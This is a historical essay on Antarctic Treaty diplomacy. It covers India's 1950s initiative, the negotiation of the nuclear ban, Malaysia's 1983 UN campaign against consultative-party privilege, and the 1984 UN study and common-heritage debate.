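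The treaty also preserved the territorial claims, as India had said an agreement could. India had no part in this either. American officials had suggested freezing the legal position during the four-power talks that began in October 1957. The difficulty at the conference was to protect the states that rejected the claims as well as those that made them. Phleger (1959) reports in *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation* that France offered a draft without the provision that signing did not mean recognising other states' claims. The American delegation told the French that it considered this provision essential. On sovereignty, India was more cautious than Nash, who was prepared to give up New Zealand's own claim in favour of an international regime.

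The history of the nuclear ban is better documented. India had raised the danger of test explosions in 1956 but did not mention them in its 1958 memorandum, where it asked only for an assurance that no activity would "adversely affect climatic and other natural conditions". Argentina proposed a ban on all nuclear explosions early in the conference. The United States wanted to keep the right to use them for peaceful work, such as blasting harbours and runways in the ice. The Soviet Union and Britain did not support a total ban at first either.

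Australia and Argentina then offered a compromise that would have allowed non-military explosions after notice to the other parties and consultation with them. Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica* records that the Soviet Union asked to delete this exception, leaving a complete ban, but said it could also accept a treaty with no article on the subject. Argentina preferred a complete ban but could accept the compromise, and New Zealand ranked a complete ban first among four options. The Soviet Union later hardened its position, and New Zealand's diplomats suspected that it was enjoying the Americans' isolation. The United States gave way on 24 November, the same day it gave way on accession.

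India may have contributed indirectly to the nuclear ban. *Particular generalisation* (Moore, 2008) credits the anti-nuclear movement of the time with influencing the ban, and Nehru was a prominent critic of nuclear testing. New Zealand's files partly support this account, because officials there thought public opinion would force them to accept a complete ban if the Soviet Union held out for one. However, Argentina proposed the ban, and the Soviet Union made it complete.

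India failed on the question of authority, because twelve governments wrote the rules and the Assembly had no part in approving them. Nash had wanted "some substantial or organic link with the United Nations", but Robert Menzies, the Australian prime minister, replied that any international authority would be cumbersome and open to mischief. The treaty refers to the UN Charter and encourages cooperation with the UN's specialised agencies. An American draft had made the Secretary-General the keeper of the treaty's records, but the final text gave that job to the United States government.

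Indian influence is nevertheless easiest to trace in the references to the UN. New Zealand's officials felt obliged to seek the Assembly's endorsement because of the assurance they had given India, and they pressed for more mentions of the UN in the text to make that endorsement more likely. Nash would probably have wanted those mentions anyway. The prospect of an Assembly debate also affected the timetable, since the Six wanted a conference late enough in the year to keep Antarctica off the Assembly's agenda.

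India had also asked that states use Antarctica "for the welfare of the whole world", and had mentioned its minerals. The first draft of the American invitation referred to uniform, non-discriminatory rules for developing resources, but the Americans removed the passage after Australia objected, and the treaty has no rules on mining.

### Nehru's interest and its decline

Chaturvedi (2013), in *Rise and decline of Antarctica in Nehru's geopolitical vision*, asks why a newly independent country that opposed colonialism never directly challenged the territorial claims. He argues that Nehru saw Antarctica as part of India's "tryst with destiny", a phrase from Nehru's speech on the eve of independence in 1947, and associated the continent with disarmament and his other hopes for a better world order more than with the question of who owned it. Chaturvedi attributes both the rise and the fall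 of the initiative to the way these ideals interacted with political pressures on India at home and abroad.

The papers of 1958 and 1959 support the part about foreign pressure. Dutt repeatedly tried to reassure Argentina and Chile, and in August 1959 he gave their feelings as his only reason for dropping the subject. The papers reveal less about Nehru's ideals, because most of them record the views of Dutt and Menon. But Nehru's reply to Nash suggests that he cared more about keeping Antarctica peaceful than about which body arranged it.

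Dutt advised dropping the subject two months before the conference opened, when Argentina had not yet proposed the nuclear ban and accession was still unsettled. Later that month, India had more urgent concerns, as Chinese and Indian troops exchanged fire on the Himalayan border. The timing of Dutt's advice suggests that India did not lose interest mainly because the treaty gave it most of what it wanted. India could have joined when the treaty entered into force in 1961, though without a vote, but it stayed out until 1983.

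## Malaysia's 1983 campaign against two-tier membership

Antarctica first reached the General Assembly's agenda in September 1983, 27 years after India's first attempt. Malaysia had campaigned for a debate for a year, and it made the formal request with Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with fewer than 100,000 people. Neither country belonged to the treaty, which by then had 28 members. Decisions were made by the 16 members with consultative status, including India, which gained that status the same month.

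### Why the question returned

Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, raised the subject of Antarctica in the UN General Assembly on 29 September 1982. According to *The Antarctica Question in the United Nations* (Hayashi, 1986), he called it the largest remaining area of land without natives or settlers and said that it belonged to the international community. (Hayashi was a legal counsellor at the UN mission of Japan, a consultative party.) Mahathir suggested that the UN could administer the continent, or that "the present occupants" could act as trustees for all nations. Under the second option, the states already in Antarctica would have stayed but become answerable to all other nations.

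Mahathir presented Antarctica as the next task after the law of the sea. In April 1982, a UN conference begun in 1973 adopted a convention making the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of mankind. The United States refused to sign, mainly because of the rules on seabed mining, but developing countries could still conclude that all states together were able to write rules for an area nobody owned. The negotiators had left Antarctica out. When governments met at Montego Bay, Jamaica, that December to sign the convention, Malaysia's foreign minister appealed to them to take up Antarctica.

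Interest in the continent's resources was growing too. Zainal Abidin Sulong, Malaysia's ambassador to the UN, later cited an estimate of 45 billion barrels of oil under the continental shelf of western Antarctica, and said that the yearly catch of krill, a small shrimp-like animal, had risen from about 145,000 tonnes in 1978 to over 500,000. Both figures are in the UN General Assembly's *Summary Record of the 42nd Meeting* (1983). The record also includes a reply from Chile's ambassador, Zegers, who said that explorers had so far detected only gas and that extracting any oil would cost too much for the time being.

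The consultative parties had agreed in 1977 to hold off mineral exploration until they had rules for it, and they were now negotiating those rules in closed meetings. Zainal found it suspicious that governments which described mining as unfeasible before the next century were working quickly and privately to decide who would regulate it. New Zealand's ambassador, Harland, replied that the parties wanted rules in place before anyone found anything worth competing for. That was a good reason to negotiate early, but it didn't justify keeping other countries out of the talks.

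Malaysia looked for support in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about a hundred states outside the two Cold War alliances. At the movement's summit in New Delhi in March 1983, the leaders included two paragraphs on Antarctica in their economic declaration, despite resistance from some participants. They first repeated the treaty's preamble almost word for word, saying that Antarctica should be used only for peaceful purposes and should not become an object of international discord. They added that it should be "accessible to all nations", and that states should exploit its resources for the benefit of all mankind and without harming its environment.

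In the second paragraph, the leaders asked the UN for a comprehensive study that would take the treaty into account, "with a view to widening international co-operation in the area". Neither paragraph describes Antarctica as common heritage. The movement's members included Argentina, which claims part of Antarctica, so a stronger text would have been hard to agree on.

### The request of August 1983

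Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda submitted their request on 11 August. In the explanatory memorandum to *Request for the Inclusion of a Supplementary Item in the Agenda*, Jacobs and Omardin (1983) acknowledged that scientific cooperation had progressed under the treaty but saw a need to examine the possibility of "a truly universal framework" through the UN. They quoted the two summit paragraphs in full. They did not declare Antarctica the common heritage of mankind, propose amending the treaty or ask the UN to run the continent.

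Some speeches went further than the formal request. In the First Committee on 28 November, Zainal said that the common heritage approach "should be considered in a future international design for Antarctica", and that the UN should explore a regime beyond the treaty. But he called Malaysia's immediate objective "truly a modest one", a study that would prejudge nothing. Jacobs, speaking for Antigua and Barbuda, denied any wish to tear up the treaty and declined to elaborate on common heritage. Malaysia formally requested something much milder than what it eventually hoped for, and the consultative parties mostly argued against that larger goal.

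In *Antarctica*, a confidential letter of 14 October from Britain's UN mission to the Foreign Office, Berman (1983) expressed further doubts about "the true nature of Malaysian intentions" after a speech by Malaysia's deputy prime minister. Berman noted that the minister had almost entirely dropped Zainal's earlier attack on the territorial claims, and that the speech contained contradictions Britain could exploit. New Zealand's diplomats wondered whether to reserve their country's rights at once, but Berman advised them to wait for the First Committee. Malaysia's position had certainly shifted since Mahathir's speech, but the government could as easily have been moderating its demands to win votes as hiding its aims.

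The item got onto the agenda without a vote. In the General Committee, states including Singapore, Pakistan, Algeria and Sierra Leone supported a debate, while the consultative parties opposed one. The consultative parties with seats on the committee jointly declined to take part in the decision. This was an early use of non-participation, in which a state announces that it is taking no part instead of voting no or abstaining. The Assembly took up the committee's recommendation on 23 September and sent the item to the First Committee.

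The consultative parties would probably have lost a vote. India had been short of votes in 1956, but UN membership had since doubled to 158, and the Non-Aligned leaders had already endorsed a study. By standing aside, the parties avoided a defeat without giving their consent.

### The consultative parties' letter

The consultative parties had agreed on their reply by 19 August, eight days after the request. Richard Woolcott, Australia's ambassador and the chairman of their group in New York, sent the final version to the Secretary-General on 5 October, and the United Nations circulated it. Woolcott wrote that the treaty was open to all countries, followed the principles of the UN Charter, kept weapons out of Antarctica, allowed inspections and protected the environment. He added that the treaty "has averted international strife and conflict over Antarctica" and that governments could not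 realistically expect to agree on anything better. He warned that undermining it might lead to an arms race and new territorial claims.

American and Soviet representatives also went together to see the Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, and in effect advised him to leave the treaty alone, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *United Nations turns the heat on Antarctica's 16-nation 'club'*.

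The consultative parties had a strong case on security, and their critics conceded much of it. Jacobs pointed out that the treaty was the first agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection. Tommy Koh of Singapore, who had presided over the last stage of the law of the sea conference, told the Monitor that the treaty had worked well. Zegers argued that governments could not have agreed on such a treaty in the climate of 1983. Recent events supported him, since Soviet negotiators had walked out of talks with the United States on medium-range missiles in Europe on 23 November, five days before the debate opened.

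But this was an argument against replacing the treaty, which the request had not proposed. The treaty's success in keeping the peace also doesn't prove that only sixteen governments should have made its decisions. Jacobs observed that the developing countries that were already consultative parties had not disturbed relations between the larger powers. In a speech recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Verbatim Record of the Forty-Sixth Meeting* (1984), Bangladesh's representative, Wasiuddin, asked how his country could spoil the harmony in Antarctica when it had no nuclear weapons and exported no arms. He said that excluding Bangladesh on such grounds was especially insulting while South Africa, under apartheid, kept its seat.

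A better argument for keeping the group small is that the treaty required consensus. A body of 158 could hardly have worked that way, and the claimant states would not have accepted majority votes on territory they regarded as their own. But many arrangements were possible between 16 decision-makers and 158.

The letter does not mention the activity requirement, the closed meetings or the complaints about UN agencies. Individual governments took up these subjects in the First Committee, where the discussion lasted nine hours, according to Beck's *The United Nations and Antarctica* (1984).

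### Accession without representation

Zainal read out the articles on membership to show that the two tiers were an "obvious structural flaw". He said most states would find "accession without representation" extremely difficult to accept. Wasiuddin compared the treaty to the social clubs of British India, which were open to Indians in theory but kept them out by blackballing, which let existing members reject a candidate.

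The most common reply was that the treaty was open. Harland said those who thought it exclusive had misunderstood it, since any UN member could join and 28 had done so. This did not answer Zainal's complaint about what a state got for joining. He had himself said that every state was welcome to join.

Zegers addressed the two tiers more directly, describing them as degrees of participation with "equal opportunities for all", and listed benefits of simple membership. A non-consultative party could attend the regular meetings as an observer, receive documents and usually get an invitation to join another country's expedition. Chile had taken Uruguayans, Peruvians and Brazilians on its own expeditions. These benefits were real, but Zegers overstated the first by calling attendance a right. Non-consultative parties attended by invitation and had done so only once, in Canberra that September.

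Harland also defended having two tiers. He argued that it made sense for states with programmes in Antarctica to play a larger part in running the system, because they take on practical, financial and legal responsibilities there and have to consult others in the same position. His argument is persuasive for questions such as rescue, transport and station management, where an outsider has little at stake and may know little. It is much less persuasive for fishing or mining, because Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda were objecting to decisions that might affect people far from Antarctica.

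Non-consultative parties disagreed about the initiative. East Germany, which said its scientists had worked in Antarctica for more than twenty years, opposed it and urged other states to join the treaty instead, but complained that some parties were holding discussions outside the treaty's machinery. China, which had joined only that year, said that some provisions placed "undue restrictions" on members, especially developing countries, and that governments inside and outside the treaty criticized this. East Germany was a close Soviet ally, so its satisfaction is weak evidence that non-consultative parties were content. China's criticism is stronger evidence of discontent, because China was a new member with good reason to stay on friendly terms with the states whose approval it would need for a vote.

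Hayashi considers the general complaint about exclusivity a misunderstanding that delegates cleared up early, and the complaint about decision-making more substantial. This seems right, because the replies established that any state could join but only partly defended the members' unequal powers.

### The price of a vote

According to Zainal, most states could not afford the research needed for a vote, so the activity requirement excluded them. Wasiuddin argued that Bangladesh had been under colonial rule when others were exploring Antarctica, and became independent with far less money and technology than they had. It would need many years to qualify, and until then its scientists would lack the knowledge that participation brings.

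Zegers answered that Chile was a developing country too and had made major sacrifices to maintain three year-round bases. He thought the harsh conditions and fragile ecosystem required expertise "which is not acquired in a day". Harland and Zegers both pointed to Brazil and India, which had just become consultative parties.

These examples show that a state did not have to be rich to qualify, but not that a small, poor state could. India had more than 700 million people and its own space programme, and Chile lies less than 500 miles from Antarctica and regarded its presence there as a national mission. Antigua and Barbuda had none of these advantages. Egypt argued that distance mattered as well, noting that four developing countries near the region had joined the treaty while many others had not. One of the four, Papua New Guinea, was a poor example because it had inherited its membership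 from Australia at independence.

Wasiuddin also proposed letting a recognised regional group take part in place of a single country, or letting a developing country affiliate itself with one or more of the treaty states. Both ideas would have kept the link between research and decisions while spreading the cost. Nobody at that meeting replied to him before the committee moved on to its decision. The consultative parties later moved partly in this direction by deciding to count cooperative research, but they did not offer groups of poor states a shared vote.

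### Closed meetings

Jacobs complained that the consultative parties had held twelve regular meetings behind closed doors, and that even their own citizens knew nothing about the decisions. Zainal added that the consultative parties received information about Antarctica that the treaty's other members did not.

The claim about decisions was wrong. Jacobs himself told the committee that the meetings had produced some 130 recommendations, on subjects ranging from the environmental effects of mining to a commemorative postage stamp. Zegers noted that the consultative parties published a handbook of their measures, which anyone could read in the UN's library, and that they had sent the Secretary-General the report of the Canberra meeting. He attributed the public's ignorance to a lack of interest and the treaty's lack of a secretariat.

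The critics had a stronger case about the discussions behind the decisions. An outsider could read a recommendation but could not find out which governments had objected to an earlier draft, or why. Zegers claimed that the meetings took place "quite openly", but Harland admitted that New Zealand and its partners had perhaps been "guilty of not doing enough to explain and publicize the Treaty system". He said that diplomacy always needs some privacy, but reported that they were considering how to open their meetings further.

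Harland's point about privacy was fair. Malaysia and its allies negotiated their own draft resolution with the treaty states in private, and it might have failed if they had done so in public. But private bargaining does not require excluding fellow treaty members from meetings for 22 years. The consultative parties admitted them a year after Mahathir's speech, and the timing suggests that outside pressure had some effect, although the excluded members had their own reasons for wanting to attend. The replies refuted the exaggerated charge of secrecy and conceded part of the accurate one. They conceded less on the minerals talks, where Harland promised only that the finished agreement would be open to other states.

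### Cooperation with UN agencies

The treaty encourages cooperation with UN agencies, but Zainal said the consultative parties had "actually rejected" cooperation with several UN bodies, including the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the UN Environment Programme. He also complained that independent scientific and conservation bodies, such as the International Whaling Commission, could not attend consultative meetings even as observers.

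Zegers replied with a long list of organisations that the treaty system cooperated with, including the two Zainal had named as well as the World Meteorological Organization and the World Health Organization. He also cited a 1975 FAO conference that had recognised the parties' work on conservation. He did not say whether any of these organisations could attend the meetings.

An abstract from the FAO helps reconcile the two accounts. It describes effective cooperation between scientists, including specialists within the UN system. But when some countries proposed an FAO body for Antarctic marine life, and others drafted proposals within the Environment Programme to amend the treaty, the treaty parties insisted on their own "special responsibilities" in the region. They were evidently happy for agencies to share data but not to make rules. Zainal was therefore wrong to suggest that the parties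 generally refused to cooperate, but right that the agencies had little influence over decisions.

Zainal also criticised the system for having no central body to review environmental effects and for leaving enforcement to individual states. Harland answered that the consultative parties had adopted nearly 70 recommendations on the environment and separate conventions on seals and marine living resources. This regulation was impressive, but Zainal had asked who would check whether states obeyed it.

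### Rules from 1959

Jacobs told the committee, "This is no longer 1959," and objected to the arrogance of believing that "a handful of countries can make decisions for the rest of us". Zainal described decolonisation as the first great trend since the Second World War and a wider sharing of international decisions as the second. He regarded Antarctica as a remnant of the order that both trends were replacing. The UN had 82 members when the twelve signed the treaty in 1959, and nearly half of its members in 1983 had joined since then, most of them former colonies.

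Jacobs found a precedent in radio. Rich countries had taken many of the best frequencies and satellite positions under a rule of "first come, first served" until, at a 1979 conference in Geneva, developing countries won recognition for the rights of newcomers. He wanted the same principle for Antarctica, with a broader group making decisions and those with experience continuing to advise it.

Zegers and Harland replied that the system had adapted to new circumstances by adding measures and conventions, without needing to amend the treaty. They were right that the rules had adapted, but they did not address who made them. Between 1959 and 1983 the number of consultative parties rose only from twelve to sixteen, while the UN's membership almost doubled.

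The treaty's age was not a decisive objection by itself. Fifty-one states founded the UN in 1945, and five of them gave themselves permanent Security Council seats with a veto, yet states that joined later accepted the Charter and valued their membership. But a state that joined the UN in 1981 immediately received a vote in the General Assembly equal to every other member's, and the Antarctic Treaty gave new members no such vote. The consultative parties did less to answer this charge than any of the others.

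### A study acceptable to both sides

The UN General Assembly's *Draft resolution* (1983) lists eight original sponsors: Antigua and Barbuda, Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore, Sri Lanka and Thailand. Indonesia, Oman, Turkey and Uganda joined them before the decision. None of the twelve was a party to the treaty. Woolcott called the text the product of "long and very delicate" negotiations between the sponsors and the treaty states.

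The sponsors asked the Secretary-General for a "comprehensive, factual and objective" study of all aspects of Antarctica. He was to seek the views of every UN member and report to the Assembly's next session, which would take up the subject again. The treaty states also gained from the wording. At their New Delhi summit, the Non-Aligned leaders had wanted the UN to take account of "all relevant factors, including the Antarctic Treaty". The Secretary-General now had to take the treaty system "fully into account", and other relevant factors came second. The request also left out the summit's aim of widening international cooperation.

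The First Committee adopted the draft without a vote on 30 November, after the African states agreed not to press an amendment about South Africa. The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 38/77 on 15 December, also without a vote. There was less agreement than Beck suggests by describing the adoption as unanimous. Zegers told the committee that Chile had not objected because it understood that the study would be strictly factual, that the Secretary-General would consult the active treaty parties in particular, and that any future discussion would respect the existing legal system. Bolivia's representative supported the same text as a first step towards an approach to Antarctica "for the benefit of all mankind".

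Malaysia and its allies had good reasons to accept such a limited text. It gave them an official study of a system they accused of secrecy, a chance for every government to comment on it, and a guaranteed debate in 1984. They could also still argue for common heritage once the study appeared.

For the consultative parties, a study was better than the alternatives. If they had forced a vote, they would probably have lost and might have faced a harsher text. Opposing a factual inquiry would also have looked bad. Jacobs had warned that the world might suspect a "sinister motive", and Sierra Leone's representative reminded the treaty states that they themselves had once called for a study of the effects of mining. New Zealand's prime minister had already told the Assembly on 4 October that he expected any study to reinforce the treaty. The text calling for the study created no committee to supervise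 the consultative parties and required no change in their practices.

The delay also helped the consultative parties. An American diplomat told The Christian Science Monitor that the "club" needed to work more openly and relax its rules, and could imagine it admitting Mexico, China and Nigeria. The newspaper described this as a way to co-opt opposition in the developing world, and a study gave the parties at least a year to try it.

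## The 1984 UN study and the case for common heritage

In February 1984 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, asked every member state for its views on Antarctica by 1 June. He repeated the request on 29 June, and by 29 October 54 of the 159 members had replied. His staff could use most of the replies only in part, because they arrived as the factual half of the study was being finished.

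The United Nations issued the study in two parts. The first covers Antarctica's geography, legal and political history, science, and resources, as well as how the treaty works. The second contains the governments' statements, in three volumes.

The staff summarised the 1983 debate as the arguments of "some States" and those of "other States", and did not decide between them. They came closest to a judgement when they wrote that the activity requirement "may be regarded by some as a high entrance fee", and added that not all of the original twelve had continuing research programmes. They also confirmed much of the consultative parties' case on security. No inspection since 1963 had found a breach of the treaty, and no state, whether or not it had joined the treaty, had tried to violate its nuclear provisions.

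In a speech on 28 November, Malaysia's new ambassador, Zain Azraai, called the study factual but incomplete (United Nations, *Verbatim Record of the Fiftieth Meeting*, 1984). He asked what the non-consultative parties could actually do as observers, and whether they and the UN agencies received information before decisions or only afterwards. He found the passages on the agencies "carefully crafted to the point of disingenuousness". He also asked about the legal status of the unclaimed sector, which was a good question because the study's legal chapter gives little more than the sector's size.

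### Who replied

The list of replies, compared with the treaty's membership at the time, shows a large difference in response rates.

| Group | UN members | Replied | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultative parties | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| Non-consultative parties | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| States outside the treaty | 127 | 26 | 20% |
| Total | 159 | 54 | 34% |

According to the United Nations record of the 1985 debate, a defender of the treaty said that more than half of the 54 governments that replied had supported the treaty system. This is weak evidence of world opinion, since treaty members sent 28 of the 54 replies. It would be just as wrong to count the 101 non-members that did not reply as critics, since most of them probably had no Antarctic policy.

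The replies also differ greatly in length. Australia's is 66 pages long and Argentina's is 21, while Antigua and Barbuda's, which sets out a plan for the whole continent, is less than two.

### The elements of common heritage

Many of the critics took the law of the sea as their model. In 1967 Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, proposed that the UN treat the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind, and the General Assembly endorsed the principle in a 1970 declaration. Kabir (1984), in *Antarctica: Condominium or Res Communis?*, traces the idea to the nineteenth century, but writes that no international forum had discussed it before 1967.

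Common heritage has no agreed definition, but lawyers usually list five elements. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention applied them to the seabed beyond national jurisdiction.

| Element | Rule for the seabed |
|---|---|
| No appropriation | No state or company may own any part of it, and the rights to its minerals belong to mankind as a whole |
| International management | An International Seabed Authority controls mining on mankind's behalf |
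| Shared benefits | The Authority shares out the proceeds, with particular regard to developing countries |
| Peaceful use | States may use the area only for peaceful purposes |
| Preservation for later generations | The Authority must protect the marine environment from mining, though the convention does not mention later generations |

Under the 1982 rules, a company that wanted to mine needed a state to sponsor it and had to propose a site large enough for two mines. The Authority would license one half to the company and reserve the other for developing countries or for its own mining arm, the Enterprise. The company would also pay fees and a share of its proceeds to the Authority.

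Each member of the Authority has one vote in its assembly, but a council of 36 controls much of the daily business. Half of the council's seats go to states with particular interests, including four for the largest investors in seabed mining. The seabed regime therefore gave extra weight to states with money and technology, though far less than the Antarctic Treaty gave to states with research stations. Neither body was operating in 1984, because the convention still lacked the sixty ratifications it needed to enter into force.

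### Antigua and Barbuda's plan

Antigua and Barbuda's submission, dated 15 August 1984, contains eleven points, which the United Nations printed in the first volume of replies. The government wanted to amend the Antarctic Treaty and place a new decision-making body at the top of the system. The existing parties would be permanent members, and states from each UN region would hold rotating, elected seats. No state or group of states would have a veto.

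This body would take over the work of the consultative meetings. A general assembly would also meet once a year at the UN in New York, with recognised conservation organisations as observers. The plan does not explain what the assembly could decide. A small secretariat, housed within the UN to avoid creating "yet another large bureaucracy", would mainly inform the public about Antarctica.

Antigua and Barbuda would have kept much of the existing law, including the articles that renounce military and nuclear activity. It would also have expanded the treaty to include the 1964 measures on Antarctic animals and plants, the 1972 convention on seals and the 1980 convention on marine living resources.

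The largest changes concerned money. States would need licences to exploit Antarctic resources, and the benefits would go into a fund open to all nations. The least developed countries would receive grants, less developed countries cheap loans, and richer countries loans on ordinary terms. The World Bank would run the fund outside its normal procedures. The consultative parties would have to suspend their talks on minerals until the new system existed.

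Lloydstone Jacobs, the country's ambassador, presented a softer version in the First Committee on 28 November. He said twice that the treaty should remain the basis for administering the region. A new authority under the treaty would include the consultative parties and "equal membership by representatives of every region". It would tax fishing and, in time, mining, and spend part of the revenue on the Antarctic environment. He did not repeat the demand to halt the minerals talks.

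The plan was more detailed than anything Malaysia had offered, but it did not make clear how voting power would be divided. If "equal" meant one seat for each of the UN's five regional groups, the sixteen consultative parties could outvote the newcomers by 16 to 5. If it meant as many seats as the consultative parties had, the newcomers could block any measure that needed a majority. Either way, a claimant state would lose its veto over what happened on land it considered its own.

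Antigua and Barbuda also did not say what would become of the territorial claims. Its submission names Article IV, which preserves them, as the article that would need amending, but gives no new wording. (Article IV may be a slip for Article IX, which contains the rules on decisions.) The plan includes international management, shared benefits, peaceful use and some environmental protection, but no clear ban on appropriation. Jacobs avoided the common heritage label too. He said his country was "not so naive" as to expect the consultative parties to accept a declaration of common heritage.

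### Malaysia's narrower demand

Malaysia no longer asked for the UN to administer Antarctica, which Mahathir had suggested in 1982. Zain told the committee that a good regime should keep the peace, promote research, protect the environment and share the fruits of any exploitation fairly. He gave the treaty credit for the first two and, with some reservations, for the third.

Zain was even willing to hear the argument that the consultative parties' experience justified letting them alone decide on research, the environment and security. But he saw no reason why experience of polar science should entitle them to divide up oil. Some of them described themselves as trustees for mankind in the minerals talks. Zain replied that trustees cannot appoint themselves and should have no material interest in the property. Malaysia would accept a minerals agreement only if states negotiated it in a forum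 that the UN had authorised, organised or found acceptable.

This was a better argument than the general complaint about accession without representation, because its supporters could accept that knowledge gives a state some authority and still dispute how far that authority extends. A government that employs glaciologists may know best where to put a fuel depot, but it has no special knowledge of how to share royalties with Bangladesh.

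Sri Lanka's representative, Jayantha Dhanapala, mentioned that states could act on this distinction by leaving the treaty alone and creating a separate international system for minerals. The consultative parties resisted separating the two. In 1985, according to the UN record, New Zealand's representative quoted an argument that the treaty's peacekeeping role was inseparable from its decision-making procedures and Article IV.

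The claimant states might have abandoned the bargain if they lost control of minerals. But the consultative parties had already put seals and marine life into separate conventions. The convention on marine living resources binds all its members to Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, including those that have not joined the treaty. A separate minerals agreement could have included the same safeguard and given other countries a vote, though the claimant states would still have had to accept it.

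### Whether Antarctica lies beyond national jurisdiction

The seabed principle applies only beyond national jurisdiction, and seven states claimed most of Antarctica. Chile's ambassador, Fernando Zegers, argued that Antarctica was not comparable to the seabed for this reason. States had reached a consensus on the seabed and outer space, he said, but Antarctica already had long-standing activities, legal rights and a working regime.

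Argentina's reply shows how uneven the historical case for these rights was. The reply goes back to a papal decree of 1493 that divided the New World between Spain and Portugal along a line from pole to pole, more than three centuries before anyone is known to have seen the Antarctic mainland. Argentina had much better evidence from the South Orkney Islands, where it had run an observatory since 1904. For forty years, Argentina was the only permanent occupant of the Antarctic. It also listed eight permanent bases, but four of these opened after 1961 and so cannot support its claim under Article IV.

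International courts have not required much activity in such places to support a claim to sovereignty. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice awarded Denmark sovereignty over eastern Greenland on fairly slight evidence of authority, partly because no other state had a better title. By that standard, a court might well have upheld a claim to the South Orkneys, but a claim to a wedge of unvisited ice reaching to the South Pole would have been harder to justify.

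Pakistan called the territorial claims in Antarctica "a vestige of the colonial era", Hayashi reports, and Ghana rejected discovery and proximity as grounds for title. Mahathir had already argued in 1982 that the continent did not belong to its discoverers, just as colonies did not belong to colonial powers. The comparison has moral force but little legal weight, because the law of decolonisation gives rights to peoples and Antarctica had no colonised people.

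They also argued that hardly any states recognised the claims. The United States and the Soviet Union rejected all seven, and three of the claims overlapped. The claimant states therefore could not treat their jurisdiction as settled, although the lack of recognition did not make their claims invalid. No court had ruled on the matter.

Common heritage had a stronger legal basis in two places. One was the sector of roughly two million square kilometres over which no state claimed sovereignty, although the United States and the Soviet Union had reserved rights even there.

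The other was the seabed around the continent, where experts thought oil was most likely to be. The claimant states believed they could establish 200-nautical-mile zones off their sectors. States that rejected the claims held that no state had jurisdiction there. If they were right, this seabed met the Law of the Sea Convention's definition of the international seabed, and the Seabed Authority could have managed it right up to the coast. Pakistan and the Philippines suggested that the Authority's powers might extend there. The argument should have embarrassed the Soviet Union in particular, which had signed the convention and recognised no Antarctic claim. But it did not apply to minerals on land, and the convention was not yet in force.

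### Whether the treaty can bind or exclude outsiders

Kabir points out that the treaty's ban on new claims does not bind outsiders. Kabir also warns that, unless the whole international community finds the rules acceptable, outsiders might fish in the area without recognising the convention on marine living resources.

Zegers replied that the treaty had become a legal regime with "general international acceptance", and that replacing it from outside would therefore be unlawful. Lawyers call a treaty an objective regime if it settles the status of a place for every state. The idea has some precedent. In 1920 a commission of jurists advised the League of Nations that states in the region could rely on an 1856 agreement against fortifying the Åland Islands, in the Baltic, even if they were not parties to it. But the UN's International Law Commission considered a general rule on objective regimes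 in 1964 and left it out of the draft that became the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The consultative parties therefore had a stronger case if they could show that their rules had become general custom.

Some of the treaty's rules probably did have general acceptance. Every delegation that spoke in 1983 wanted to keep Antarctica free of weapons, and no state had acted against that aim since 1961. General acceptance of the consultative parties' exclusive right to make new rules is much harder to find. A state can accept a ban on weapons without accepting that the parties who wrote it may also decide who drills for oil. Many governments had stayed silent for twenty years, but some of them did not exist when the treaty began, and few had any reason to protest before mining became a prospect. Once the subject reached the UN, dozens of governments spoke, and many objected to the parties'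 exclusive right to make rules.

The consultative parties' power to exclude outsiders was mostly practical. In 1977 they had promised to "endeavour to ensure" that nobody explored for minerals until they agreed on rules. They could enforce this against their own companies. Against a Malaysian company, a claimant state could invoke its sovereignty, while the United States could do little more than apply pressure. But the treaty's members included all the countries near Antarctica and every declared nuclear power, as Australia's ambassador, Richard Woolcott, told the committee. An expedition that defied them would have had trouble finding a port.

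A treaty binds only the states that join it. Malaysia was therefore not bound by the Antarctic Treaty, and Chile could likewise stay out of a new UN treaty that made Antarctica the common heritage of mankind. Zegers said that Chile would take no part in any alternative mechanism. The Assembly could declare Antarctica the heritage of mankind, but its resolution would not cancel a claim or oblige anyone to hand over royalties. Antigua and Barbuda's plan needed the agreement of all sixteen consultative parties, including those that would lose their vetoes.

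The legal argument therefore ended in a stalemate, in which neither group could make rules for the other. Zain asked who had given the consultative parties their exclusive right to decide, and by what authority. Legally, states need no permission to make rules for themselves. Whether sixteen of them should settle questions that affect all the others is a political question, and Malaysia's case there was stronger on minerals than on the running of research stations.

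### Whether sharing the proceeds would invite mining

Common heritage is in tension with conservation. The Seabed Authority exists to organise mining as well as limit it, and it has no proceeds to share unless somebody mines. Antigua and Barbuda's fund would have had the same problem. Fishing was the only large industry it could have taxed in 1984, so poor countries would have gained far more if oil companies had moved in.

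The critics were open about their interest in this wealth. Kabir hoped that a universal regime would give poorer countries "access to untapped wealth" and help redistribute the world's riches. Dhanapala told the committee that states would soon exploit Antarctica's minerals and had to decide now how to divide the benefits. Neither treated leaving the minerals in the ground as the obvious way to preserve them for later generations.

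A licensing body whose members depend on royalties has a reason to grant licences, although it can refuse them, and Antigua and Barbuda also proposed more protection than the seabed model required. The consultative parties could hardly press this objection, since they were drafting their own mining rules for a convention that never took effect.

Stopping their talks might have helped or harmed conservation, because the 1977 promise not to explore depended on timely agreement. A long halt could have extended that restraint for years, or it could have persuaded some governments that no agreement was coming and they were free to explore. To prevent this, Antigua and Barbuda would have needed to propose an explicit ban on mining during the halt, and it did not.

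### The debate of November 1984

The First Committee took up the study on 28 November, less than two weeks after delegates had received it. Malaysia had hoped to set up a small UN committee to examine the study in detail. It would have included treaty members and outsiders from every region and done much of its work in private. Malaysia first sought the backing of the Non-Aligned Movement, but according to Hayashi the movement declined, mainly because India and Argentina opposed the idea. India, then chair of the movement, had become a consultative party itself.

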